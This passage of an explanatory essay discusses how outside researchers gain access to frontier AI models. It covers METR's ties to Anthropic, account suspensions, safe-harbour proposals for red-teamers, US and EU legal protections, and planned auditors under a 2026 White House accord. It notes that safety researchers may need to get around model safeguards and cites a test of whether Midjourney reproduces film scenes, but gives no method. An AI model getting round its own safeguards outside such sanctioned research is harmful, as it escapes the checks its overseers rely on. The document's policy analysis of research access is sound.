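Safeguards such as those on Claude Fable 5 widen the gap by blocking some legitimate research. Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 first to organisations with important software to protect, so a university group with excellent security could still have failed to qualify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies, where appropriate, to give evaluation teams the versions with the fewest safeguards. That helps people who test models for danger more than it helps researchers who want to use a strong model as an assistant, for example to look for faults in another system.

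### Permission, credits and publication

Outsiders who get access still depend on the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and free tokens. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR wrote the first draft of the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

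Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that these ties have not silenced it. They are weaker evidence that other evaluators feel free to criticize. A small group that depends on one company for most of its access has more to lose from a critical report, and the public never hears from researchers whose requests for access the company turned down.

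### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers can also study a closed product without the company's approval, but they risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. Companies' terms often forbid trying to get around safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films, and Midjourney suspended his account.

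*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed two kinds of protection for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The technical safe harbour matters because a company that has promised not to sue could still stop a researcher's work by suspending their account.

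American law only partly protects outside researchers. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, however, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias counts as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing technical locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

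Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. However, the code is voluntary, and the companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators.

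### Auditors under the White House accord

The United States has put more emphasis on audits. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Trump that contains voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check those controls against.

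The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors, as companies do with their financial auditors. Financial auditors, however, work to established standards and can lose their licence or be sued for approving false accounts. AI auditors will need comparable rules before their approval means as much. It would also help if they had to disclose, as METR did, which requests the company refused and which conclusions rest on evidence it removed.

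A strict audit of internal controls could establish whether a company tests its models as it says it does and reports incidents on time, but it would not let the Oxford doctors find out what patients do with a chatbot's advice, or let a linguist compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. For studies like these, researchers need access whether or not the company has made a claim about the subject.
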